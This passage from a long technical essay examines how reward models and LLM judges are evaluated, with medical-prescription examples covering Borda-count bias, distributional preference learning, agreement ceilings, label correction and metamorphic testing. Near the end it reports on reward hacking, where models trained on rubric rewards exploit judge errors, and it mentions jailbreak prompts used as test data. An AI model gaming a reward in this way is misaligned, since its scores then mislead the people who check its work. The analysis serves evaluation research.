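Suppose instead that the physicians all have the same opinion but are unsure of it, and each picks X 60% of the time. X again wins 60% of comparisons, and the scorer learns the same lead of 0.41. If each physician saw the pair only once, even a million more comparisons would not distinguish the two situations, but asking the same physicians again would. Committed physicians would repeat their choice, whereas unsure ones would contradict themselves 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The difference matters to a hospital because unsure physicians would probably accept either prescription, while committed ones would object if a colleague chose the one they rejected.

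Ratings cause a different problem. A scorer trained with squared error learns the average rating, which can put first an action that no physician would choose. Suppose two schools of practice rate three prescriptions from 1 to 5:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First school | 5 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Second school | 1 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Average, schools equally represented | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Average, 60% from the first school | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

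With equal numbers from each school, the scorer ranks Z first, although every physician prefers another option. The average doesn't show whether Z is a sensible compromise or a half-measure that would leave the patient worse off than either X or Y. The ranking also depends on which physicians are recruited. Z comes first when the first school supplies between 45% and 55% of the ratings, and outside that range the larger school's favourite does.

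Suppose the same physicians compared the prescriptions in pairs. If equal numbers came from each school, they would split evenly on every pair and the scorer would rate all three prescriptions the same. If 60% came from the first school, the scorer would rank them X, Z, Y, which is the first school's order. The second school's choices would shrink the gaps between the scores but not change the ranking.

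### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the scorer's input. Examples include a physician's school, a pulse reading that the physician took but nobody wrote down, and a lapse of attention.

A scorer trained on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss provably ranks actions by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. An action's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the alternatives, over all the raters and circumstances in the data. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to learn any set of scores. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that there is a single best solution.

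The Borda count can differ from majority opinion. Suppose 60% of physicians rank three prescriptions X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. A 60% majority prefers X to each alternative, but Y has the highest Borda count because it beats Z in every comparison and X in 40% of them.

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
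| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y has the highest average, so the scorer ranks it first. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives Y a lead of about 0.3 over X. Without Z, X would lead by 0.41. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda voting, which can pass over an option that would win every head-to-head vote.

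Developers can therefore change how a scorer ranks two good prescriptions by adding a poor one to the comparisons. They add poor ones whenever they create unsuitable examples by altering good prescriptions or using ones written for other patients. If physicians of one school object more strongly than physicians of another to a prescription written for another patient, including it can change which school's favourite the scorer ranks higher.

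The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their opinions, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose the 40% actually thought X was better than Z, so their honest ranking was Y, X, Z. If they reported this ranking, X would beat Z every time and come first with an average of 80%. They could make Y come first by falsely ranking X last. A physician paid to label a few hundred cases has little reason to do this, but a manufacturer supplying labels for its own product might.

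The theorem describes an idealised scorer, trained on pairs sampled at random from a fixed list of replies. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, but language models can write an almost unlimited number of different replies, and the model being trained changes while developers are still collecting comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits Dai and Fleisig with both points. Real training pairs therefore don't meet the theorem's sampling condition, and a scorer trained on them may depart from the Borda ranking.

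### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one option. Suppose three-quarters of physicians rate prescription A at 5 and B at 4, because A has a slight advantage. The other quarter believe A is dangerous and rate A at 1 and B at 5. The average rating is 4.0 for A and 4.25 for B. But A wins 75% of comparisons, so a scorer trained on comparisons scores A higher than B by ln 3, about 1.1.

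Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to university. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students, so a scorer trained on their comparisons gives lower scores to replies that mention it. This saves most users a minor annoyance but denies a minority the information they need to pay for their studies.

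Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons and average ratings give the same ranking if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every action, independently for each. Ordinary inattention might come close to meeting this condition, but two schools with opposite views do not, because they disagree much more about some prescriptions than others. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average rating from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

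This supports collecting ratings, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that averaging them could be dangerous because it gives full weight to people with extreme preferences. In the example of A and B, the worried quarter decides the result. This is good if they have noticed a real drug interaction, but they have too much influence if they rate every unfamiliar prescription 1.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

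Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a scorer should predict a range of possible scores for each action instead of a single number. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the scorer outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a beats b is

P(a preferred to b) = Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)]

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the other version, the scorer assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels, so it can represent a split in which some physicians rate a prescription very high and others rate it very low.

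The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. For about half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful reply, and for the rest the less harmful one. The researchers trained the scorer on both halves together, without labels showing which instruction the raters had followed. They then had it score pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

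| Scorer | Harmful reply preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, both, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, both, ranked by lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new scorer preferred harmful replies less often than the standard one when the researchers ranked each reply by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores, which penalises replies that score badly under either instruction. When they ranked replies by average score instead, the new scorer preferred harmful replies 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard one did.

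A hospital could use the same rule to withhold any prescription that a substantial group of physicians would rate very low. However, the rule favours actions that nobody strongly dislikes. With the two schools above, it would always choose Z, because X and Y each get a 1 from somebody. This may be right for a filter, but it would make it hard for an effective treatment with determined opponents to pass.

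The method can also estimate how much hidden context a dataset contains. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate r², the share of the variation in predicted scores that comes from visible differences between the replies. The mean-and-standard-deviation version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The score-level version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness labels alone. Because r² depends on the version of the scorer, a developer can use it to compare datasets under one version, but a particular value isn't a reliable sign of a problem.

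A wide distribution doesn't show what caused it. In HH-RLHF, the researchers already knew that the raters had followed two different instructions. With physicians' labels, the same spread could come from rival schools of thought, missing facts or careless ratings. Separate distributions for X and Y also don't show whether the physicians who like X are the ones who reject Y. To find that out, a developer needs to know who gave each label.

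### The ceiling on agreement with one expert

Divided opinion also limits a scorer's test accuracy. Suppose experts judge prescriptions suitable or unsuitable, and the reference label for each case comes from one expert drawn at random. If a share m of experts give the more popular verdict on a case, no scorer can match the label with probability above m. The best possible accuracy is the average of m over all cases.

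If experts are unanimous on 70% of cases and split 60/40 on the other 30%, the ceiling is

0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.88

To reach 88%, a scorer must predict the majority verdict every time. Two randomly chosen experts would agree slightly less often, on 85.6% of all cases. On the split cases, both would give the majority verdict with probability 0.36 and both the minority verdict with probability 0.16, so their overall agreement would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.52 = 0.856. A scorer that always predicts the majority verdict can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with one another, even if its medical judgment is no better than theirs.

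Developers often know only how often two experts disagree. If that rate is d and there are two possible verdicts, the ceiling lies in the range

1 − d ≤ ceiling ≤ [1 + √(1 − 2d)] / 2

Evenly split cases give the lower limit, and occasional dissenters give the upper limit. In the HealthBench example, where d = 14.4%, the range is 85.6% to 92.2%.

A reported accuracy above the ceiling means that the reference labels are not what the calculation assumed. Often the developer has used consensus labels. Suppose a new panel, drawn at random from the profession, votes on each case. A larger panel is more likely to reach the profession's majority verdict, so its labels become easier to predict:

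| Source of each reference label | Highest possible accuracy | The same scorer's agreement with a random expert |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Majority of 3 experts | 89.4% | 88.0% |
| Majority of 9 experts | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| Majority of the whole profession | 100% | 88.0% |

A developer could truthfully report 100% accuracy on the last kind of label, even though a randomly chosen physician would give a different opinion 12% of the time.

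The developer may also have tested on easy cases. The TCM prescription scorer reached 98.52%. If labels came from randomly drawn physicians who split 60/40 on disputed cases, even the best scorer would be expected to miss 40% of those cases, so at most 3.7% of the test cases could be disputed (1.48 / 40). Luck can't realistically explain the score, because with 2,982 test cases and a true ceiling of 88%, chance would typically move the result by only about 0.6 points.

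A scorer can also exceed the ceiling if its input contains clues about who gave the label. If each department's physicians label their own department's cases, a scorer can learn that one department favours gentler prescriptions and use this to predict its labels. The scorer's predictions do improve, but the improvement would not help a hospital whose physicians have different habits. The same is true of a scorer that has learned only one school's opinions.

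### Forced choices and response sets

The ceiling calculation treats every split as a conflict, but some experts would accept either answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) developed a framework for this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A forced-choice form makes a rater pick one option, such as "suitable" or "unsuitable". A response-set form lets the rater mark every reasonable option, which adds a third possible answer, "both".

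Their model explains a forced choice in three steps. Each rater starts with a stable response set, meaning the options the rater would consistently endorse after careful thought. Errors can then change it, for example if the rater misses a sentence in the notes. Finally, a rater who still considers several options reasonable has to choose one of them. In matrix form,

O = F E θ*

θ* lists the share of raters with each stable response set. E contains the probabilities that errors turn one response set into another, F contains the probabilities of choosing each option from a given response set, and O is the resulting split of forced choices.

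Suppose 50% of physicians consider a prescription only suitable, 10% only unsuitable, and 40% think either verdict is reasonable. A tenth of that 40% overlook a reason in the prescription's favour and endorse only "unsuitable". The observed response sets are then 50% suitable, 14% unsuitable and 36% both. When forced to choose, three-quarters of the "both" group pick "unsuitable" to be safe. The final count is

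suitable: 50% + 9% = 59%
unsuitable: 14% + 27% = 41%

Physicians may split 59% to 41% on whether a prescription is suitable even though 90% of them would accept "suitable" after careful thought. The same split would appear if 59% insisted that the prescription is suitable and 41% insisted that it isn't. A hospital whose policy is to pass any prescription that at least 70% of physicians find acceptable should pass this one in the first case and withhold it in the second.

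Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, forced choices cannot reveal the response sets unless the form has an option for each possible set. Adding a clearly defined "either is reasonable" option to a two-option form solves this. Having more physicians fill in the original form would only make the estimate of the 59/41 split more precise.

Forced choices can also lead a hospital to select the wrong judge model. Suppose physicians consider 60 of 100 prescriptions suitable and 20 unsuitable, and think either verdict is reasonable for the remaining 20. When forced to choose, they mark those 20 "unsuitable". Judge A would match the physicians on all 100 if asked which verdicts are reasonable, but when forced to choose, it marks the disputed 20 "suitable". Judge B marks them "unsuitable", but also passes 10 prescriptions that every physician rejects. Judge B would score higher on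 the forced choices, matching the physicians on 90 prescriptions to Judge A's 80.

| | Agreement with forced choices | Verdicts that physicians consider unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80% | 0 |
| Judge B | 90% | 10 |

The usual test favours judge B because it counts A's harmless choices as errors.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by using judges to filter texts and to estimate how many have a certain property. The conference version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges selected by their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. The data concerned properties of text such as toxicity, fluency and factual consistency, so the loss could be larger or smaller for prescriptions.

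The experiment also had to simulate the human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues assumed that a rater who picked the negative option, such as "factually inconsistent", would also have accepted the positive one with some probability β. They varied β over the range they had measured in judge models, where estimates for different judges ran from 0.1 to 0.53 on one fluency task. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3, so how much the problem matters in practice depends on how often real raters would accept both answers, which the experiment did not measure.

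They recommend measuring the squared difference between the share of physicians who endorse each option and the judge's probability of endorsing it. If a developer already has a large set of forced choices, physicians can rate a small sample both ways to estimate F. In the simulations, 100 such cases worked almost as well as knowing F fully.

This shortcut assumes that raters with the same response set choose from it in the same way. The model assumes equal error rates for all raters. Physicians may well differ in both respects. For example, a cautious physician might choose "unsuitable" whenever both verdicts seem reasonable, while a colleague chooses the other. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may violate their assumption about forced choices. Their framework covers only ratings with discrete options, so a developer would have to divide a continuous match score into categories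 before applying the framework.

### Estimating error rates without a right answer

Some statistical methods try to estimate raters' error rates without reference labels. Latent-class models assume that every case has an unobserved true category and infer it from the pattern of agreement among raters. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains that their model estimates how common each category is and a confusion matrix for each rater, which gives the probability of each verdict for each true category.

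Researchers usually fit the model with the EM algorithm. The algorithm starts with the majority vote as a provisional truth and estimates how often each rater departs from it. It then recalculates the probable truth for each case, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps with the new estimates until they settle.

The key assumption is that raters err independently once the true category is fixed. Suppose three physicians are each wrong on 10% of cases, whichever category is true. Any two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

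0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

A researcher who observes 82% agreement, and assumes that physicians err independently and at the same rate, can infer an error rate of 10%. An error rate of 90% would fit equally well, so the researcher must also assume that the physicians are right more often than not. If error rates differ between physicians, the researcher can generally still estimate them with three physicians. Their yes-or-no verdicts form eight patterns with seven independent frequencies, and there are seven unknowns: the share of suitable prescriptions and each physician's sensitivity and specificity.

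Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough if they judge cases from two populations with different shares of suitable prescriptions. Each population provides three independent frequencies, so together they provide six, which matches the number of unknowns (two shares, two sensitivities and two specificities). This works only if each rater's error rates are the same in both populations. The TCM prescription scorer would probably fail that condition if the populations were two hospital departments, because it was less accurate in gynaecology than in internal medicine.

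Both methods fail when raters share mistakes. Suppose three physicians from one school learned the same false rule, which gives the wrong verdict on 20% of cases. On every case, each physician independently departs from the school's verdict 10% of the time. Any two physicians still agree on 82% of cases, and the model still estimates an error rate of 10%. Their true error rate is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

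The model has estimated how often the physicians depart from their school's teaching. A scorer trained on the school's labels would learn the same false rule, so adding it as a fourth rater would appear to confirm the result.

Judge models are especially likely to share mistakes because they learn from overlapping texts and from one another's outputs. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) therefore drops the assumption that judges err independently, but can then give only a range of possible answers. For example, if a judge passes 70% of the prescriptions it reviews and is known to be right about at least 80% of all those it reviews, the share that is suitable could be between 50% and 90%. This range depends on outside evidence for the 80% figure.

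Repeated answers from one model are not independent ratings either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ignoring the correlation between them makes the estimated error rates too low and the confidence intervals too narrow. It adds a parameter for the correlation and recommends checking a small labelled sample before relying on the model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead models dependence between particular judges, such as those that share a prompt. These methods are useful when judges share only some errors. If all the judges make the same mistake, their agreement looks the same as if they were all right.

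The model needs a true category for every case, which is a more basic problem when the ground truth is contested. If six of ten physicians belong to one school and four to another, the model will probably treat the larger school's verdicts as the truth on disputed cases and report high error rates for the other four, though those rates would measure how unpopular their views are on the panel.

### Correcting an average with a few expert ratings

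Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the independence assumption by using some expert ratings. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), it combines predictions on a large unlabelled sample with a small labelled sample to produce a more precise estimate.

Suppose a scorer gives 10,000 prescriptions an average of 0.84. A panel of experts rates another 200 from the same source on the same scale from 0 to 1, and the scorer rates them too. The scorer averages 0.83 on those 200 and the experts average 0.77, so the correction is −0.06:

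corrected average = 0.84 + (0.77 − 0.83) = 0.78

The correction works even if the scorer is badly biased, because the 200 cases show the size of the bias. The scorer's accuracy does affect the precision. If the two samples are separate and random, the standard error is approximately

√(s_r² / 10,000 + s_d² / 200)

where s_r is the standard deviation of the scores and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences between expert ratings and scores. If s_r is 0.25 and s_d is 0.20, the standard error is 0.014 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.81. If the experts' own ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30, using only those 200 ratings would give a standard error of 0.021. The hospital would need about 440 expert ratings to match the combined estimate.

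A poor scorer can make the estimate worse. If s_d were 0.35, the standard error would rise to 0.025, and the hospital would do better to ignore the scorer. A later version of the method, PPI++, adjusts the weight of the scores to prevent this. When the scores carry little information about the experts' ratings, the estimate depends mostly on the ratings.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* recommends prediction-powered inference over latent-class models for estimating a rate in a population, because it needs weaker assumptions. However, prediction-powered inference corrects only the average. As with GPT-4o's empathy scores, subtracting the same amount from every score would leave large individual errors, so a hospital can't use the method to check whether a particular patient's prescription is safe.

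For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers can instead correct for the scorer's known error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares this approach, which treats the judge's verdict as a measurement with error, with prediction-powered inference. If the scorer passes a fraction t of prescriptions, the share that experts would call suitable is

q = (t + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

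With t = 0.84, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.55, q is 0.39 / 0.50 = 0.78. If a scorer passes suitable and unsuitable prescriptions almost equally often, the denominator is close to zero, and small errors in the estimated sensitivity or specificity cause large errors in q.

Both corrections need expert-rated cases that represent the cases being scored. If doctors choose the 200 cases because their scores look suspicious, the average difference will not apply to the other 10,000. Some recent extensions of prediction-powered inference let researchers choose cases as they go, if the analysis accounts for how they chose them.

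A correction for one system may also be wrong for another. Suppose a hospital switches to a system whose prescriptions the scorer overrates by 0.15, perhaps because they are longer. If the new system's average score is 0.86, the old correction lowers it to 0.80, which makes the system look better than the previous one, which scored 0.78. The right correction lowers it to 0.71. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that, for this reason, judges' error rates cannot in general carry over between systems. It recommends auditing a random sample, correcting scores only where the expert-rated cases cover the system being tested, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values.

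The corrected average estimates the rating that the panel would have given all 10,000 prescriptions. A panel from another school might rate the same 200 cases 0.20 below the scorer, which would give a corrected average of 0.64 instead of 0.78. Each figure would be a sound estimate of its own panel's opinion. A panel drawn at random from both schools would give an estimate of the profession's average opinion, with all the problems of averages. Forced choices also affect the result, as Guerdan and colleagues point out, because the correction treats each human rating as the right answer. The corrected average would also not show that a whole panel was wrong, as one might have been about goshajinkigan, and more ratings from the same panel would only narrow the confidence interval.

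## Experiments that change the inputs, the labels or the scorer

Comparing a reward model with experts can't reveal a mistake that the experts share. Experiments partly avoid this problem. A researcher changes one thing, such as a fact in a patient's record, and observes how the score changes. The researcher only needs to know which way the score should move, and physicians who would write different prescriptions can often agree on that.

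### A decisive fact and a change of wording

Suppose a woman has liver heat, and her prescription includes motherwort, a herb that physicians avoid in pregnancy because it can make the womb contract. A scorer gives the prescription 0.90. A researcher adds "She is twelve weeks pregnant" to the record and scores the same prescription again. The score should fall sharply. If the researcher instead rewords the record without changing the facts, the score should hardly change.

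A single edit is not enough, as these invented scores show:

| Record | Prescription | Sound scorer | Blind scorer | Keyword scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | With motherwort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Reworded | With motherwort | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| "Twelve weeks pregnant" added | With motherwort | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| "Not pregnant" added | With motherwort | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "Twelve weeks pregnant" added | Without motherwort | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.48 |

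The blind scorer ignores the pregnancy. The keyword scorer responds to the word "pregnant" rather than to the combination of pregnancy and motherwort. It would pass a test that only added the pregnancy, because its score drops by 0.40. But its score also drops when the patient is recorded as not pregnant, and it gives a low score to a prescription without motherwort.

The test also has to examine the output that users will rely on. The TCM prescription scorer covers pregnancy in its written analysis but not in its match score, so a hospital that filtered prescriptions by match score alone would miss any pregnancy warnings.

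Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) applies it to clinical prediction models. The paper requires a cited authority, such as the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, for each expected change, and the size of each edit must follow clinical convention. It leaves two further checks, which need clinicians, to later work. Citing an authority is easy for motherwort in pregnancy but would be much harder for a pale tongue, which Kampo and conventional physicians would weigh differently. These tests therefore mostly cover the undisputed parts of a field.

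An edit can also seem to rule out the original answer when it doesn't. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) altered medical exam questions, for example by negating a clinical phrase. Clinicians confirmed that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of cases, so a model that kept its answer had not necessarily overlooked the change. Researchers who test a scorer should therefore have clinicians judge the edited cases first, without seeing the scores.

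*Reward Auditor* (2025) tests the effect of rewording by comparing a reward model's confidence in the same preferences before and after. Pairing the measurements removes the differences between easy and hard cases, which makes a small systematic drop in confidence easier to detect. The method also reports the size of the drop, which matters because with enough pairs even a trivial drop is statistically significant.

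### Deleting the key advice

The published test closest to the pregnancy example edits the answer instead of the record. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied rewards that add up the points a judge model gives an answer on a rubric. The researchers edited a language model's answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways and measured how the reward changed. They compared the usual sum with two alternatives. One groups the same criteria without rewording them, and credits a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The other, ProRubric, also rewrites each group and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

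| Edit to the answer | Usual sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | about +1 | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

When the reward was the usual sum, deleting the most important recommendation changed it no more than a paraphrase did. An answer could lose its key advice, gain one medical term and score more than 6 points higher. ProRubric penalises the needless test, but it deducts only as much for deleting the key advice as it adds for naming an item.

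Part of this insensitivity may come from the answers. A small, 4-billion-parameter model wrote them, and if the judge had already marked the key advice as inadequate, deleting it could not lower the score much. Starting from physician-approved answers would make the experiment more convincing. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score each step of medical reasoning, grades the severity of its spoiled examples from minor to critical. Researchers could use such grades to test whether a scorer deducts more for more dangerous errors.

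### Picking the best of several replies

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PRMB*, spoiled replies on a larger scale, using 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy with six sessions each. They treated the counsellor's original reply as the better one. Language models wrote the worse replies and were told to introduce subtle faults from a list of 21 bad experiences that psychotherapy clients have reported, such as a therapist who doesn't listen. Reward models and judge models then either compared two replies or had to rank the original above four spoiled ones.

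Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the pairs. Individually, they chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. They were unanimous on 84% of pairs, and their majority agreed with the label on 96%, so the labels are mostly sound. It follows from these figures that all three chose the original in 80% of pairs, two did in 16%, and all three preferred the supposedly spoiled reply in the remaining 4%.

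All 16 models did worse with five replies than with two. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 86% on pairs and from 40% to 73% on sets of five. The best model on pairs, a reward model based on Llama 3.1, fell from 86.5% to 67.0%. If software drafted five replies and showed a counsellor the one this model scored highest, it would pass over the best reply about a third of the time, more than twice as often as the result on pairs would suggest.

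Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to keep their preferences consistent when several flawed replies compete. However, some of the drop is expected because the original has to beat all four alternatives. A scorer that won each comparison 86.5% of the time, independently, would win all four only 56% of the time. The Llama-based model did so 67% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a judge model that was 78% accurate on pairs, the same calculation gives 37%, but the actual figure was 73%. The comparison is inexact because the two sets contain different spoiled replies, but it provides no evidence that extra candidates confuse the models further.

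Another weakness of the design is that a scorer could do well by recognising the style of the source, because the better reply always comes from the source case and the worse one from a language model told to introduce a fault. Zhou and colleagues removed replies of extreme length, which rules out the crudest shortcut. Adding model-written replies without deliberate faults would test for the others.

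Every type of fault shares this weakness, so comparing results between types is more informative. Six leading models averaged 85.8% accuracy on pairs involving a therapist's misbehaviour, such as judging the client, and 79.4% on pairs involving harmful effects of treatment, such as loss of hope. A scorer used as a filter in counselling would be more likely to miss harmful effects than misbehaviour.

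### Replacing the rater

A researcher can also keep the case fixed and change the scorer. If two equally good scorers give different verdicts on the same patient, the verdict depends partly on which scorer the hospital uses.

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, had language models read 189 interviews and estimate each person's score on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression. The maximum score is 24, and the usual screening threshold is 10. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring methods to create 880 raters. Lin compared their estimates with the scores from questionnaires that the interviewees had completed themselves.

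The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, and stable differences between people for only 10.5%. Even if all the variation from interactions between person and rater were attributed to the person, the person's share would be 31%. If a clinic compared two patients rated by different models, the difference in their scores could therefore reflect the models more than the patients.

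Two raters can rank people equally well and still produce very different decisions. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same area under the curve (AUC), 0.81 and 0.80. But out of 100 people, 30 of them above the threshold, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss 1. Their decisions must differ for at least 56 of the 100 people, because Mistral flags 56 more.

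Much of this difference comes from the raters' general severity, which a clinic can correct. Lin used questionnaires from 40 people to reset each rater's threshold. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and the chance that two raters disagreed about a person fell from 40% to 20%. The remaining disagreement is harder to remove because the raters rank people differently.

Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", but kept the interviews and symptom descriptions the same. This should not have affected the results, yet the share of people flagged moved by a median of 21 percentage points. The format bias in the prescription quality score is another case where the form of the answer alone changed the result.

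Lin also found that raters whose scores changed little when the instructions were reworded tended to have a higher AUC (correlation 0.71). But choosing the version of each model least sensitive to wording did not beat a sensible default, so a rewording test is better for identifying bad raters than for finding the best one. Internal consistency, how well a rater's eight symptom scores agree with one another, had no relation to AUC across raters (correlation 0.02).

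The 30% figure depends on which raters Lin included. The largest model had 21 billion parameters, none of the models reasoned before answering, and some combinations were poor. Among 44 raters with conventional settings, two raters still disagreed on 31% of people. No clinicians rated the interviews, so the study can't show whether replacing a psychiatrist would matter less than replacing a model.

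### Training with different judges

Changing the judge also changes what a language model learns from it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model on medical questions with the same rubrics but five different judges. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before this training. Afterward, the copies' scores ranged from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini.

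Taking the plain average of DeepSeek-V3.1's and Gemini's ratings lowered the score from 0.338 for DeepSeek alone to 0.307, because Gemini was the weaker judge. Liu and colleagues then excluded answers on which the two judges' ratings differed by more than 1.2 points on a 5-point scale. This removed about 5% of the answers, and the score rose to 0.347.

Their full method, RaRE, also gives more weight to a confident judge. Each judge assigns a probability to every rating from 1 to 5, and its weight is

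weight = 1 / (1 + variance of its ratings)

Suppose one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, and the other splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The second judge's average is 3 with a variance of 4, so it gets a weight of 0.2, while the first gets a weight of 1. The combined rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3) / 1.2 = 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, RaRE reached 0.364. Without the exclusions, the same weighting gave 0.330, which is lower than either judge alone.

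The evidence that excluding disputed answers helps is weaker than these figures suggest. On a subset of 1,000 questions, Liu and colleagues tried several cut-offs:

| Answers excluded | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

There is no obvious reason why excluding 2% should do harm and excluding 5% should help. Training runs vary by chance, but the paper's confidence intervals for HealthBench account only for the choice of questions. Liu and colleagues also picked the cut-off using questions from the same benchmark as the final result. On a science test, where they trained each model five times, RaRE's advantage over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant.

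Even if excluding disputed answers raises the average, Liu and colleagues warn that it could remove cases in which one judge correctly notices a danger that the other misses. In a field with rival schools of thought, it would also leave the trained model without guidance on the questions they disagree on.

### Judges from other families

Training against one judge raises that judge's scores by design, so judges from other model families provide a better check. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries. When they added criteria based on experts' judgements to the reward, two outside judges that weren't given those criteria both rated the resulting answers higher. The average score rose only from 0.743 to 0.755, but the model can't have achieved this just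 by adapting to the training judge's scoring patterns.

Outside judges can also contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges that saw no rubric compared answers from before and after rubric training. On medical questions, both preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. On science questions, DeepSeek preferred the untrained model in only 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. With only one judge, the researchers would have reached a firm conclusion about science that depended on which judge they chose.

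When outside judges agree, they may be repeating a mistake from texts they were all trained on. If a widely copied web page wrongly lists a herb as safe in pregnancy, judges from three companies may all approve a prescription containing it for a pregnant patient.

In Lin's results, raters often made the same errors. When every rater flagged the same number of people, each disagreed with the questionnaire about 24% of people, on average. If their errors had been independent, two raters would have disagreed with each other about 36% of people (2 × 0.24 × 0.76). They disagreed about only 18%, so both differed from the questionnaire in the same way for about 15% of people. Shared training may explain this overlap, but all the raters also read the same interviews, and someone may have reported a symptom on the questionnaire without mentioning it aloud.

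Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria, but both made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, such as crediting an answer that met only half of a criterion or merely touched on the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these errors reflect the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than weaknesses particular to one model. But the errors may also be similar because OpenAI built both judges. Repeating the comparison with judges from different companies would help to separate the two explanations.

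### Correcting the labels

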